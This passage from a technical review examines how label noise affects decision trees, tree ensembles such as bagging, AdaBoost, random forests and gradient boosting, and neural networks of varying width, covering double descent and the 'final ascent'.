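where $R(T)$ is the number of training errors, $|T|$ is the number of leaves and $\alpha$ is the price of a leaf. The two splits around the 50-year-old add two leaves and remove one training error, so pruning undoes them if $\alpha$ is above 0.5. If eight neighbouring patients in the group really were ill, two splits around them would remove eight errors and survive until $\alpha$ reached 4. Practitioners usually choose $\alpha$ by checking predictions on held-out data. However, pruning treats a lone patient with a correctly recorded rare illness exactly like the clerk's mistake. Feldman's singletons pose the same problem.

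### How much trees grow when labels are noisy

Brodley and Friedl (2011; first published in 1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, counted the leaves that label noise adds to decision trees on five datasets. For each dataset, they worked with experts to identify pairs of classes that people would be likely to confuse, such as grassland and wooded grassland in satellite data. They then swapped training labels within those pairs and left the test labels unchanged. The table gives the average number of leaves over ten runs and the trees' accuracy on the land-cover data.

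| Noise within pairs | Land cover | Credit | Road images | Outdoor scenes | Fire severity | Land-cover accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 188 | 76 | 178 | 45 | 576 | 85.6% |
| 5% | 271 | 90 | 234 | 98 | 577 | 83.1% |
| 10% | 322 | 100 | 281 | 138 | 582 | 80.8% |
| 20% | 402 | 114 | 352 | 187 | 587 | 75.9% |
| 40% | 468 | 127 | 433 | 255 | 590 | 67.0% |

These tree sizes were measured after pruning, so pruning at a fixed setting did not stop the trees from fitting wrong labels. At the 5% level, the land-cover data had 106 wrong labels and the tree gained 84 leaves, or about four leaves for every five errors. At the 40% level, it had 900 wrong labels but the tree gained only 280 leaves. Wrong labels were probably common enough by then to share leaves, and sometimes to form the majority in one.

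Adding noise barely enlarged the fire-severity tree, but the tree already had 576 leaves without it. Brodley and Friedl suspect that the original severity ratings were too subjective, or that the weather measurements could not separate the severity levels. An unusually large tree can therefore indicate that the features do not predict the labels, but it does not show which of the two is at fault. Trees also tend to grow with the number of training examples, even after pruning, so the smaller trees found after cross-validated filters removed suspect examples may be partly due to the smaller datasets.

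Noise makes trees grow larger, so the best limit on their size is lower for noisier data. In *Loss-Complexity Landscape and Model Structure Functions* (2025), the best depth for regression trees, which predict numbers, was lower under strong noise than under weak noise, and error on new data began to rise just beyond that depth.

### Why the early splits can survive

The splits near the top of a tree rest on many examples, and symmetric noise affects them much less. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016), in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, analysed the two-class case. At noise rate $\eta$, a class whose true share of a large group is $p$ appears to have a share of $(1-2\eta)p+\eta$, which is closer to one half. The gain of a split is the amount by which it reduces Gini impurity, and noise shrinks the gain of every split by the same factor:

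$$\text{gain}_{\text{noisy}}=(1-2\eta)^2\,\text{gain}_{\text{clean}}.$$

When each label in a two-class problem is flipped with probability $\eta$, the expected Gini gain of every split is multiplied by $(1-2\eta)^2$, which is 0.36 at 20% noise and 0.04 at 40%. The ranking of the splits does not change, so with unlimited data the algorithm chooses the same split as it would with correct labels. The majority vote in each leaf is also the same if $\eta$ is below 0.5. Entropy, a popular alternative to Gini impurity, lacks this guarantee. Ghosh and colleagues constructed a case in which 40% noise reverses the entropy ranking of two splits, although the best split generally stayed the same in their simulations.

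With limited data, a smaller gain is harder to tell apart from chance. Let $\rho$ be the difference between the true shares of the two classes in a leaf. The leaf's vote then survives the noise with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the leaf holds

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\rho^2(1-2\eta)^2}\ln\frac1\delta$$

examples. For a leaf with one true class and a 1% chance of failure, this gives 26 examples at 20% noise and 231 at 40%. The bound is cautious: by the exact calculation, 13 examples are enough at 20% noise.

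This robustness does not extend to a tree grown until its leaves are pure. With unlimited data, splitting a group that has only one true class would gain nothing. In a finite sample, some split almost always looks useful by chance, so the tree keeps splitting until its groups are far too small for the theorem to apply. More data mainly gives such a tree more leaves, rather than more examples per leaf. Ghosh and colleagues tested trees on a simple checkerboard pattern. Even with 20,000 training examples, trees with very small leaves were still fragile, whereas trees with a minimum of about 50 examples per leaf could cope with 30% noise.

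They also tested trees with that minimum leaf size on six real datasets, using correct test labels. Flipping 20% of the training labels lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, and flipping 40% lowered it by between 6 and 18. On simple synthetic data, trees with larger leaves were also robust to asymmetric noise of 40% in one class and 20% in the other, which the theorem does not cover. Correct labels were still the majority in both classes, so the majority vote in a large leaf could still be correct.

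### Searching harder for a small tree

Standard decision tree algorithms choose one split at a time and do not revise it later. An exhaustive search can find the tree with the fewest training errors for a given number of splits, so it might fit more of the wrong labels. *Optimal Hypersurface Decision Trees* (He, 2025) tested this on synthetic data from 50 random trees, each with two slanted splits. The training sets had 100 examples, and noise moved up to 25% of the labels to the next class.

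With 25% noise, the tree that generated the data matched exactly 75% of the given labels. The optimal two-split tree matched 76.4% on average, so it must have fitted some wrong labels. Its accuracy on correctly labelled test data was still 95.7%, compared with 98.1% when trained without noise. Two splits give only three leaves, which is too few to isolate 25 errors even with an optimal search.

A standard tree with four splits fell from 91.2% to 87.8% over the same range of noise. Most of the gap between the two methods existed before any noise was added, because the data came from trees with slanted splits, which the standard tree could not use. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which method to prefer on real data, but it shows that finding the best fit need not cause much overfitting when the tree is small enough.

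### Bagging, randomisation and AdaBoost

An ensemble lets many trees vote. Dietterich compared three ways of getting different trees out of one dataset:

- Bagging trains each tree on a bootstrap sample, which takes as many random draws as there are examples and can draw the same one repeatedly.
- Randomisation gives every tree the full dataset but picks each split at random from the 20 best candidates.
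- AdaBoost trains trees one after another and increases the weight of examples that the latest tree got wrong.

Bagging, randomisation and AdaBoost all used the same tree algorithm, C4.5. Bagging and randomisation used 200 trees, and AdaBoost used at most 100. The noise experiment covered nine datasets on which at least two of the methods had differed significantly. Dietterich gave 0%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples a random wrong label and then ran ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the remaining tenth, with a different tenth held out each time. Each cell in the table shows the number of datasets on which the first method was significantly better than the second, significantly worse, or tied.

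| Comparison | 0% noise | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging against a single tree | 4–0–5 | 6–0–3 | 5–0–4 | 7–0–2 |
| Randomisation against a single tree | 5–0–4 | 5–2–2 | 4–1–4 | 5–2–2 |
| AdaBoost against a single tree | 6–0–3 | 3–3–3 | 2–3–4 | 3–6–0 |
| Bagging against AdaBoost | 0–5–4 | 5–1–3 | 6–1–2 | 6–0–3 |
| Randomisation against AdaBoost | 1–6–2 | 3–2–4 | 5–1–3 | 5–0–4 |
| Bagging against randomisation | 3–3–3 | 5–1–3 | 6–1–2 | 2–0–7 |

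AdaBoost was the best method on clean labels, but it did worse than bagging once 5% of labels were noisy. At 20% noise it was the worst method, and it did worse than a single tree on six of the nine datasets.

The counts do not show how large the differences were, and Dietterich warns that the statistical test finds too many differences. The test labels were also noisy. In a two-class problem with 20% noise, a true error rate of $e$ is measured as $0.2+0.6e$, so a real gap of 5 points is measured as 3. This makes ties more likely at high noise, but it cannot explain why AdaBoost went from winning to losing.

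AdaBoost's weights can explain why it fits wrong labels. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the total weight on examples that the latest tree misclassified. AdaBoost multiplies the weight of every correctly classified example by $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. The misclassified examples then have exactly half of the total weight.

Suppose 20 of 100 training examples have wrong labels and the first tree predicts every true label. Measured against the given labels, it makes 20 errors. The boosting update then gives those 20 examples half the total weight, so each counts four times as much as a correctly labelled one. If the second tree also predicted every true label, its weighted error would be 50%, the same as guessing, so it can do better only by fitting some of the wrong labels. Dietterich tracked the weights on a medical dataset with 20% noise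 and found that the mislabelled examples' share of the total quickly approached one half, and that many of the individual trees were close to guessing.

Bagging, unlike boosting, does not give more weight to misclassified examples. Each bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the examples on average, so each wrong label is missing from the training data of about the same share of trees. Dietterich suggests that these omissions change the trees considerably and so make their votes more varied. Bagged trees became more diverse as noise increased, while randomised trees, which each train on every wrong label, did not. This fits his explanation, which he left for further research.

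A bagged ensemble can still memorise wrong labels. A mislabelled example appears in about 63% of the bootstrap samples, and an unpruned tree trained on it returns the wrong label for that input. The majority vote then usually returns it too, so $M$ is close to 1. The wrong label affects predictions for new inputs less because the trees isolate the example in different ways. One tree may separate a mislabelled patient by age and another by weight, so their leaves overlap mainly around that patient. If age were the only feature, the leaves would overlap almost completely and bagging would barely help.

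### How deep the trees in a forest should be

A random forest combines bagging with another source of variety: at each split, the algorithm considers only a random selection of the features. Standard software grows the trees to full depth, or close to it. If each tree's prediction has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two trees have correlation $\rho$, the average of $B$ trees has variance

$$\rho\,\sigma^2+\frac{1-\rho}{B}\,\sigma^2.$$

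With $\rho=0.3$ and 500 trees, averaging removes about 70% of the variance. Full-depth trees benefit greatly from averaging because they have high variance and low bias. Choosing features at random reduces the variance further by lowering $\rho$. The shared part, $\rho\sigma^2$, remains regardless of the number of trees. Shallower trees can reduce it, but they increase bias.

In *Trees, Forests, Chickens, and Eggs*, Zhou and Mentch (2021) studied how the best tree depth for a forest depends on noise. They simulated numerical outcomes from a linear rule plus noise and varied the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance due to the rule divided by the variance of the noise. With 100 examples and 10 features, forests of shallow trees predicted best at ratios of 0.05 and 0.14, and error rose as the trees deepened. At 0.42 and 2.07, deeper trees predicted better. With 500 examples and 100 features,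 deeper trees started to predict better at a lower ratio.

They also tested whether forests predict well because they fit every training label, as some researchers had proposed. They trained regression forests of 500 trees on 2,000 MNIST images to predict whether each digit was a 1. Full-depth forests reached zero training error without bootstrap sampling but never with it, yet adding trees reduced test error by nearly the same amount in both cases. Even forests whose trees had only 10 leaves improved sharply over a single tree, although deeper forests did better on this nearly clean data. The improvement therefore came from averaging and did not require fitting every training label.

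Zhou and Mentch largely accept that bagging and random feature choice already regularise the forest, which is an objection to also limiting tree depth. They had argued in earlier work that random feature choice acts like shrinkage, as a linear analogue illustrates. If many small linear models each select some of a set of uncorrelated features, averaging the models multiplies a feature's usual coefficient by the share of models that selected it. A feature chosen in 60% of the models keeps 60% of its coefficient. Smaller models select fewer features and so shrink the coefficients more, as shallower trees would. At moderate noise the shrinkage built into a forest may be enough, and pruning adds a noticeable benefit only when noise is very high.

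In *Alpha-Trimming*, Surjanovic, Henrey and Loughin (2024) trained forests on 500 examples and varied the minimum number of examples a group needed before a tree could split it. The table shows the typical size of the prediction error (root mean squared error) when the noise had a standard deviation of 1.

| Smallest group a tree may split | No signal | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
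| 5 (default) | 1.016 | 1.053 | 1.228 |
| 50 | 0.998 | 1.030 | 1.377 |
| 200 | 0.986 | 1.023 | 1.735 |
| 500 | 0.974 | 1.058 | 2.218 |

The default did about 4% worse than the best setting in the same column when there was no signal, and 3% worse when the signal was weak. The most restrictive setting did 81% worse than the best when the signal was strong. Deep trees are therefore safer for someone who does not know how noisy the data are. Tuning the size is better still. Surjanovic and colleagues do this by pruning each tree more heavily where the signal is weak, and they set the overall amount of pruning using the examples that each bootstrap sample left out. Across 46 datasets, their pruned forests were often better than default forests and never significantly worse.

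Both studies added noise to numerical outcomes, so their thresholds do not carry over directly to flipped class labels. The six-dataset experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, which flipped labels, included forests of 100 trees. At 40% noise, the forests lost at most 13 percentage points of accuracy, while single trees lost up to 18. Those forests also had a minimum leaf size of 50, so the result does not show how full-depth forests would perform.

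### Gradient-boosted trees

Gradient boosting, now a leading method for tabular data, adds trees in sequence, like AdaBoost. Each new tree fits the gradient of a loss; this gradient measures how the current predictions should change. With two classes and the usual logarithmic loss, an example's gradient is the predicted probability minus the given label (0 or 1), so its size never exceeds 1. In AdaBoost, an example's weight relative to the weights on other examples can grow without limit as the ensemble's score for the opposite label rises. This difference probably makes gradient boosting slower than AdaBoost to fit wrong labels.

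In *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise*, Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues (2024) used measurements of 13,611 dry beans from seven varieties to study how boosted trees fit wrong labels. They gave 10% of the training examples wrong labels and ran 100 rounds of boosting. At first, the model mostly predicted the true variety for the mislabelled beans. This phase, in which a model fits the general pattern before it fits individual wrong labels, is called early learning. The model then gradually predicted the wrong labels more often, and they became as common as the true ones after about 60 rounds with asymmetric noise and about 95 with symmetric noise. In a run with 30% noise, accuracy on correctly labelled test data fell as training accuracy rose, and fell faster with asymmetric noise. Stopping after fewer rounds limits the harm in the same way as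 restricting the size of a single tree.

The study also tried to detect the wrong labels during training. One of its four methods uses an example's margin, which is the model's score for the given label minus its highest score for any other label. It averages the margin over five rounds and flags the example if the average is negative. The other three use probability ratios, the model's confidence and correctness over time, and the size of the gradients. Detection accuracy is the share of all examples whose labels a method correctly identifies as right or wrong, so a method that flags nothing scores 90% when 10% of the labels are wrong. The table compares this baseline with the best of the four methods under asymmetric noise.

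| Noise rate | Flag nothing | Adult (incomes) | Covertype (forest cover) | Breast Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 99.7% | 83.1% | 92.1% |
| 20% | 80% | 99.2% | 82.9% | 90.8% |
| 30% | 70% | 98.6% | 81.0% | 85.3% |

At 10% noise on Covertype, even the best method did worse than flagging nothing. The high detection accuracy reported on Adult is hard to reconcile with the classifier's accuracy. With two classes, the margin method is right about an example exactly when the model predicts its true label. At 30% noise, the model predicted about 86% of the test labels correctly. If it also predicted the true label for 86% of the mislabelled training examples and for all the others, detection accuracy would be about 96%, but the reported figure for this method is 98.5%. Each experiment was also run only once, so the Adult results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

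Detecting wrong labels accurately did not always improve predictions. At 30% noise, removing or relabelling the flagged examples raised test accuracy on Adult from 85.9% to 86.1% at best. On Breast Cancer, accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.0%, a difference of only a few cases in a dataset of 569. On Covertype, every combination of detection and correction lowered accuracy, from 76.9% to 74.6% or less. About 40% of the examples that the margin method flagged there had correct labels, so removing them discarded useful data and relabelling them created new errors.

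## Experiments that vary the size of a neural network

The number of parameters in a neural network is a poor guide to how many wrong labels it can fit, so experimenters measure this by training networks of different sizes on corrupted labels. In a decision tree, by contrast, the number of leaves limits how many isolated wrong labels the tree can fit, because it fits each one by giving it a leaf.

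### The random-label test

In the best-known experiment of this kind, from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images a label drawn at random from the ten classes. They trained several standard networks on these labels with the same settings they used for the real ones. With real labels, every network below reached 100% training accuracy.

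| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1.6 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.4 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.7 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.2 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

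Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting real ones. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network matched 95.2% of the random labels. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted all the labels, and test error rose steadily with the share of random ones.

These results undermined the explanation that huge networks predict well because training in effect limits them to simple functions. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* explains, a learner limited in that way would have had a high training error on random labels, because no simple function matches them, but the training error was close to zero. The experiment provides less evidence about the effect of size, since the four networks in the table have similar numbers of parameters and all had enough capacity to fit almost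 any labels.

Arpit and colleagues varied the capacity of networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, two-layer networks with 4,096 units per layer came close to the best possible validation performance when the data were clean, but noisy data required larger networks. They suggested that extra capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the other examples. But on CIFAR-10, they saw no relationship between capacity and validation performance when the noise consisted of random labels. They also used "noise" for images replaced with random pixels, so the MNIST result is only weak evidence about wrong labels.

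### Double descent as networks get wider

Nakkiran and colleagues compared network sizes in much finer steps. They trained versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, whose four groups of layers had widths $k$, $2k$, $4k$ and $8k$. The standard network has $k=64$, and they also trained many narrower ones. They gave between 0% and 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images a random wrong label. Every network trained for 4,000 passes through the data, without weight decay or dropout, on randomly shifted and mirrored images.

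With no added label noise, test error fell as the networks widened, levelled off around the interpolation threshold, and then fell again. With label noise, test error rose to a peak instead of levelling off. More noise raised the peak and moved it to wider networks, as expected if wrong labels take more capacity to fit. Beyond the peak, wider networks predicted better even though they fitted every wrong label.

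Other changes that made the training set harder to fit also moved the peak, including shifting and mirroring the images and adding examples. For convolutional networks of certain widths, quadrupling the training set did not reduce test error, because the larger set brought the network close to its interpolation threshold. A similar peak can appear over training time when the network's size is fixed.

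Nakkiran and colleagues proposed a rule based on effective model complexity, the number of examples that a training procedure can fit. When this number is far below or far above the size of the training set, increasing it should improve predictions. When the two are close, increasing it may improve predictions or make them worse. They could not predict how wide this range is, which limits the rule's use for choosing a network.

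### Why a barely sufficient network suffers most

A straight line has two parameters, just enough to fit two points. Suppose the points lie at $x=1$ and $x=1.1$, and the second label is wrong by 0.1. The line through both points has a slope that is wrong by 1, so its prediction at $x=11$ is wrong by 10. A line fitted to many points would mostly average out the error, and a flexible curve could bend to meet the wrong label while leaving distant predictions almost unchanged.

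Linear regression shows the same pattern in numbers. With $n$ examples, $p$ independent Gaussian features and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, fitting the noise adds an expected squared error of

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}\quad(p<n-1),\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1}\quad(p>n+1),$$

where the second expression is for the minimum-norm solution. With 100 examples, the added error is about $\sigma^2$ at 50 parameters, $10\sigma^2$ at 90, $11\sigma^2$ at 110, $\sigma^2$ again at 200, and $0.11\sigma^2$ at 1,000.

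Nakkiran and colleagues think something similar happens in deep networks. At the threshold there is effectively only one way to fit all the labels, and forcing the network to fit the wrong ones ruins its predictions elsewhere. A larger network can fit the labels in many ways, and training tends to find one that harms its predictions less. If this is right, networks near the threshold should be especially sensitive to chance, and averaging several of them should help most there, which is what Nakkiran and colleagues found when they tried averaging.

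Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, tested averaging more thoroughly. They redrew 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and trained five-layer convolutional networks of 13 widths, with eight runs at each width. Single networks had the usual peak in test loss. They also averaged the predictions of networks sampled by a noisy form of training, which approximates an average over all the networks that are plausible given the data. The test loss of this average had no pronounced peak. However, the noisy training included a penalty that the single networks lacked, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging. A second experiment isolated it better by averaging ordinary networks, and the peak in test error disappeared when at least 32 networks were averaged.

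They also repeated the experiment with every label random. No network could then predict better than chance, but the loss still varied greatly with width. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. It is 2.303 for a model that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10%. Near the threshold, the average loss of single networks was 8.659, because they made confident predictions that were mostly wrong. Averaging the networks' predictions gave a loss of 2.303. A rise in test loss therefore need not mean more wrong predictions.

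Researchers disagree about whether label noise causes the peak. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (Gu, Zheng and Aste, 2023) argues that noisy data strongly influence it. The researchers trained two-layer networks on 4,000 MNIST images. Test error fell steadily with width when they added no noise, but peaked when they randomised 10% or 20% of the labels. Nakkiran and colleagues believe the underlying cause is a mismatch between the data and the functions that the network represents easily, and that label noise is one way to produce this mismatch. Labels generated by a fixed rule too complicated for the network to learn would have the same effect, even though a better model could predict all of them.

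Their experiments on CIFAR-100 and translation tasks support this view, since test error peaked even without added label noise. The evidence is not decisive, because standard benchmarks already contain some labelling errors. A peak in test error at some width shows that the network can only just fit its training set, but does not by itself show that any labels are wrong.

### What wide networks do with the mislabelled images

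In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) measured accuracy separately on correctly labelled and mislabelled images. They trained convolutional networks with base widths from 1 to 64 on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, for 4,000 passes over the training data and without regularisation. The narrowest networks fitted mostly correct labels and almost none of the wrong ones, so the memorised fraction $M$ was close to 0. Wider networks fitted more labels of both kinds, until at width 15 they fitted every label and $M$ was 1.

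$M$ stays at 1 for all wider networks, while test error falls. To find out what changes, Gamba and colleagues removed some of the fine detail from each training image and measured how the loss responded. At the threshold, small changes to an image raised the loss sharply, especially for mislabelled images. Wide networks kept predicting the given label across much larger changes, including when that label was wrong. They had therefore fitted each wrong label over a broad region of similar images, rather than in the narrow spike that harmless interpolation is usually thought to involve.

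Gu and colleagues examined the layer just before the output, where a network represents each image as a list of numbers. For each mislabelled image, they found the correctly labelled images with the most similar representations and checked whether most of them belonged to the mislabelled image's true class. The share of mislabelled images that passed this check rose and fell with test accuracy as width changed. Beyond the threshold, for example, wider networks were more likely to represent a 4 labelled as a 9 similarly to correctly labelled 4s.

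The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of similarity. Gamba and colleagues tested near-copies of a training image and found that a wide network extends the wrong label to them. Gu and colleagues compared different images of the same class, and test images differ from training images in this way. A wide network can therefore mislabel near-copies of a mislabelled image and still classify most test images correctly. The wrong label would do more harm if the network were used on data with many near-copies of training images.

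This works only where most labels are correct, as with a vote among nearest neighbours. Gamba and colleagues tested a case where most were wrong by changing 80% of the labels in 20 of CIFAR-100's classes. Test error still followed double descent on the other 80 classes but not on the 20 corrupted ones, although wide networks fitted the labels in those 20 classes just as smoothly.

### The final ascent

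In all these experiments on randomly corrupted labels, the widest networks did better than those at the peak. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, found that test loss can rise again at still larger widths when noise is high relative to the amount of data. They call this second rise the final ascent.

Their theory uses a two-layer linear network whose first layer is random and fixed. It has $p$ hidden units and learns from $n$ examples with $d$ input features. The true rule is linear, and each numerical label has added noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Training adjusts the second layer, with a penalty $\lambda$ on the size of its weights. The test loss, measured against noiseless labels, splits into three parts:

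$$\text{test loss}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}_{\text{clean}}+\text{variance}_{\text{noise}}.$$

The clean variance comes from the random choice of training inputs and first layer, and would exist even if every label were right. The noise variance comes from the errors in the labels. Three ratios determine the result: the relative width $\gamma=p/d$, the noise-to-sample-size ratio $\kappa=\sigma^2/(n/d)$, and the scaled penalty $\lambda_0=\lambda/(n/d)$. When $n$, $d$ and $p$ are all very large and $n$ is much larger than $d$, the noise variance is

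$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\left(1+\gamma+2\lambda_0-S-\frac{\lambda_0(1+\gamma+\lambda_0)}{S}\right),\qquad S=\sqrt{(\gamma+\lambda_0-1)^2+4\lambda_0}.$$

As width grows, bias falls, the clean variance rises and then falls, and the noise variance keeps rising towards $\kappa$. The table gives the total test loss, calculated from the paper's formulas. A model that always predicts zero has a loss of 1.

| Relative width $\gamma$ | No noise, $\lambda_0=0.1$ | $\kappa=0.5$, $\lambda_0=0.01$ | $\kappa=0.5$, $\lambda_0=0.1$ | $\kappa=0.5$, $\lambda_0=0.5$ |
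|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.517 | 0.741 | 0.702 | 0.698 |
| 1 | 0.156 | 0.480 | 0.464 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | 0.037 | 0.483 | 0.419 | 0.408 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.490 | 0.434 | 0.379 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.499 | 0.489 | 0.452 |
| Limit of very large width | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Wider networks always do better when the labels are clean, but with label noise the loss is lowest at an intermediate width and then rises, which is called the final ascent. Stronger weight decay makes this rise steeper by lowering the loss at intermediate widths. It does not raise the loss in the limit of large width, which is 0.5 in every case, so the steeper rise is not a reason to avoid weight decay.

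The limit is the same because a fixed penalty loses its effect as the network widens. With more hidden units, the second layer can produce the same output from smaller weights, which makes the penalty smaller. If the penalty grew in proportion to width, with $\lambda_0=\kappa\gamma$, the loss in the limit would be $\kappa/(1+\kappa)$. For $\kappa=0.5$ that is 0.33, lower than any value in the noisy columns. In this linear model, then, the ascent comes from combining noise with a penalty that stays fixed as width grows.

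### Where the final ascent appears in real networks

Xue and colleagues tested two-layer networks on MNIST, and ResNet34s and vision transformers (an image-recognition design built on attention) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The ascent appeared with all three designs. For some experiments, they split the training data and trained a separate network on each part to measure variance. As they added noise, the variance curve changed from a single hump to a hump followed by a rise, as the theory predicts.

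Whether the final ascent appeared could depend on the strength of weight decay. On CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise and squared-error loss, a weight decay of 0.0005 produced ordinary double descent, while 0.001 produced a final ascent.

Larger training sets weakened the ascent. On CIFAR-10, with 60% noise and cross-entropy loss, it appeared when networks trained on a twentieth of the images but not on a fifth. On MNIST, with squared-error loss, it appeared with a twentieth of the data but not with half. The choice of loss may also matter. For networks trained on a fifth of CIFAR-10 with the same weight decay, 20% noise produced the ascent with squared error, but even 60% noise did not with cross-entropy.

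However, more data does not always help in the linear model. In simulations with 100 input features, a penalty of $\lambda=0.2$ and a very wide network, the noise variance was $0.25\sigma^2$ with 20 examples, $10.5\sigma^2$ with 100 and $0.33\sigma^2$ with 400. It was highest when the number of examples equalled the number of features, for the same reason that label noise most affects a network just large enough to fit its training data. With few examples and a small penalty, the noise variance fell again at large widths, without a final ascent.

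Asymmetric noise made the ascent more likely on CIFAR-10. With the full training set and 40% noise, the ascent appeared when the noise was asymmetric but not when it was symmetric, and 30% asymmetric noise was enough to produce it. The asymmetric noise changed labels in only five of the ten classes, for example from truck to automobile. If 30% of the entire training set is mislabelled, as the paper's definition implies, then 60% of the images in those five classes have wrong labels. A network that learns the majority label will misclassify many images from those classes, so this result may be due to the wrong majority labels as much as to width. Asymmetric noise made no obvious difference on CIFAR-100, where it was less concentrated.

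Xue and colleagues also varied density, the fraction of a layer's weights that remain after the others are removed at random before training. In a three-layer version of their linear model, reducing density to $\alpha$ has exactly the same effect as dividing $\lambda_0$ by $\alpha$, so keeping a fifth of the weights would move a network from the $\lambda_0=0.1$ column of the table to the $\lambda_0=0.5$ column. In real networks, adjusting density achieved a lower test loss than adjusting weight decay.

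With low noise, denser networks had lower test loss, but with 40% noise on CIFAR-10 or 50% on MNIST, an intermediate density was best. An intermediate density was also best for a large network trained on photographs of cars with natural labelling errors from web searches, at noise rates of about 30% and 70%. When width and density were varied together, wide networks with very few trainable weights had the lowest loss. A wide network can therefore do well with noisy labels if something other than width limits its effective capacity.

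Training methods designed for noisy labels sometimes strengthened the ascent. With early-learning regularisation, which keeps a network's predictions close to those it made earlier in training, the ascent appeared on the full CIFAR-10 training set at 40% symmetric noise. Without it, no ascent appeared at 60% noise on a fifth of the data. The ascent also appeared with DivideMix, and reducing density improved the results of both methods. Xue and colleagues tested only these two methods, but they expect others of this kind to behave the same way because all of them stop a network from fitting certain examples too closely.

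### When a larger network is better

Two later studies report that width helps even with noisy labels. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around to zero at 113. They trained on half of the 12,769 possible sums and gave up to 80% of those random wrong answers. Beyond the interpolation threshold, wider networks were at least as accurate as narrower ones and generally had lower test loss. Stronger weight decay moved the threshold to wider networks. The results included weight decay and heavy noise, so the two do not always produce a final ascent.

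This task is unusually favourable to large networks. An exact rule generates every correct answer, and the wrong answers are spread over 112 alternatives. Even at 80% noise, the given label has a 20% chance of being the correct answer and only a 0.7% chance of being any particular wrong one. Liu and Lu also found exceptions. With two other activation functions (the function each unit applies to its input), accuracy stopped improving beyond a certain width. A network that had to give the same answer for $a+b$ and $b+a$ could not fit wrong labels that differed between the two, so it never interpolated. Its accuracy did not change consistently with size.

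*TPV* (2025) contradicts the theory of the final ascent more directly, because label noise caused less variance in the predictions of its wider networks. Its experiments added mild Gaussian noise to numerical targets, and some of them fine-tuned already-trained networks. Neither condition resembles training from scratch with many flipped labels. The linear model of Xue and colleagues also predicts falling noise variance in some settings, so the two results probably describe different conditions. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found that larger deep networks had the advantage of finishing training close to their best test error, and this held across several optimisers, learning rates and batch sizes. Their finding concerns how test error changes within a run, not how the final error varies with width.

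The designs differ in ways that account for much of the disagreement.

| Study | Data and noise | Weight decay | Measure | Widest networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakkiran and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 0–20% symmetric | None | Test error | Better than at the peak |
| Gamba and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 20% | None | Test error | Better than at the peak |
| Gu and colleagues | 4,000 MNIST images, 0–20% | None | Test error and loss | Better than at the peak |
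| Xue and colleagues | MNIST and CIFAR, often part of the data, up to 60% or more | 0 to 0.001 | Mainly test loss | Worse than intermediate widths when noise is high for the amount of data |
| Liu and Lu | Modular arithmetic, up to 80% | Varied | Test error and loss | Usually the best |

A network that can only just fit its training labels performs poorly in nearly all of these experiments, and making it considerably wider usually helps. Whether even more width helps depends on the amount of noise relative to the number of training examples. The evidence favours the wider network when it is trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set with 20% symmetric noise and little regularisation. With a few thousand examples and half the labels wrong, an intermediate width may give a lower loss, particularly with strong weight decay. Changing the width will not correct the errors if most of the labels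 for some kinds of input are wrong.

The choice also depends on whether the user needs accurate classes or accurate probabilities, because the final ascent was found mainly in test loss. Comparing networks on held-out data may mislead if those labels are noisy too. Symmetric noise shrinks the measured gap in error rate between two networks but leaves the better one ahead on average. As Cheng and Spiegel point out, this ordering is not guaranteed for cross-entropy, so noisy held-out labels can change which width appears best.

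Comparing widths at a single value of weight decay can also put wider networks at a disadvantage. In the linear model, a penalty that grew with width removed the final ascent. Xue and colleagues kept weight decay fixed within each comparison of widths, so their experiments don't show how much of the ascent in real networks would remain if they had tuned weight decay separately for each width.

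## Experiments that vary regularisation and training time

A network of fixed size may fit nearly all the wrong labels in its training set or almost none, depending on how it is trained. Regularisation makes isolated labels harder to fit. Shorter training helps only if the network fits the correct labels before the wrong ones, which usually happens with images but not in every task.

### What makes a lone wrong label costly

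Weight decay adds a penalty to the training loss in proportion to the sum of the squared weights. Suppose 1,000 examples truly belong to class $+1$, but one has the given label $-1$. A linear model has one feature that all the examples share and one extra feature for each example, which no other example has. Training minimises

$$\sum_i\big(\tilde y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2+\lambda\|w\|^2,$$

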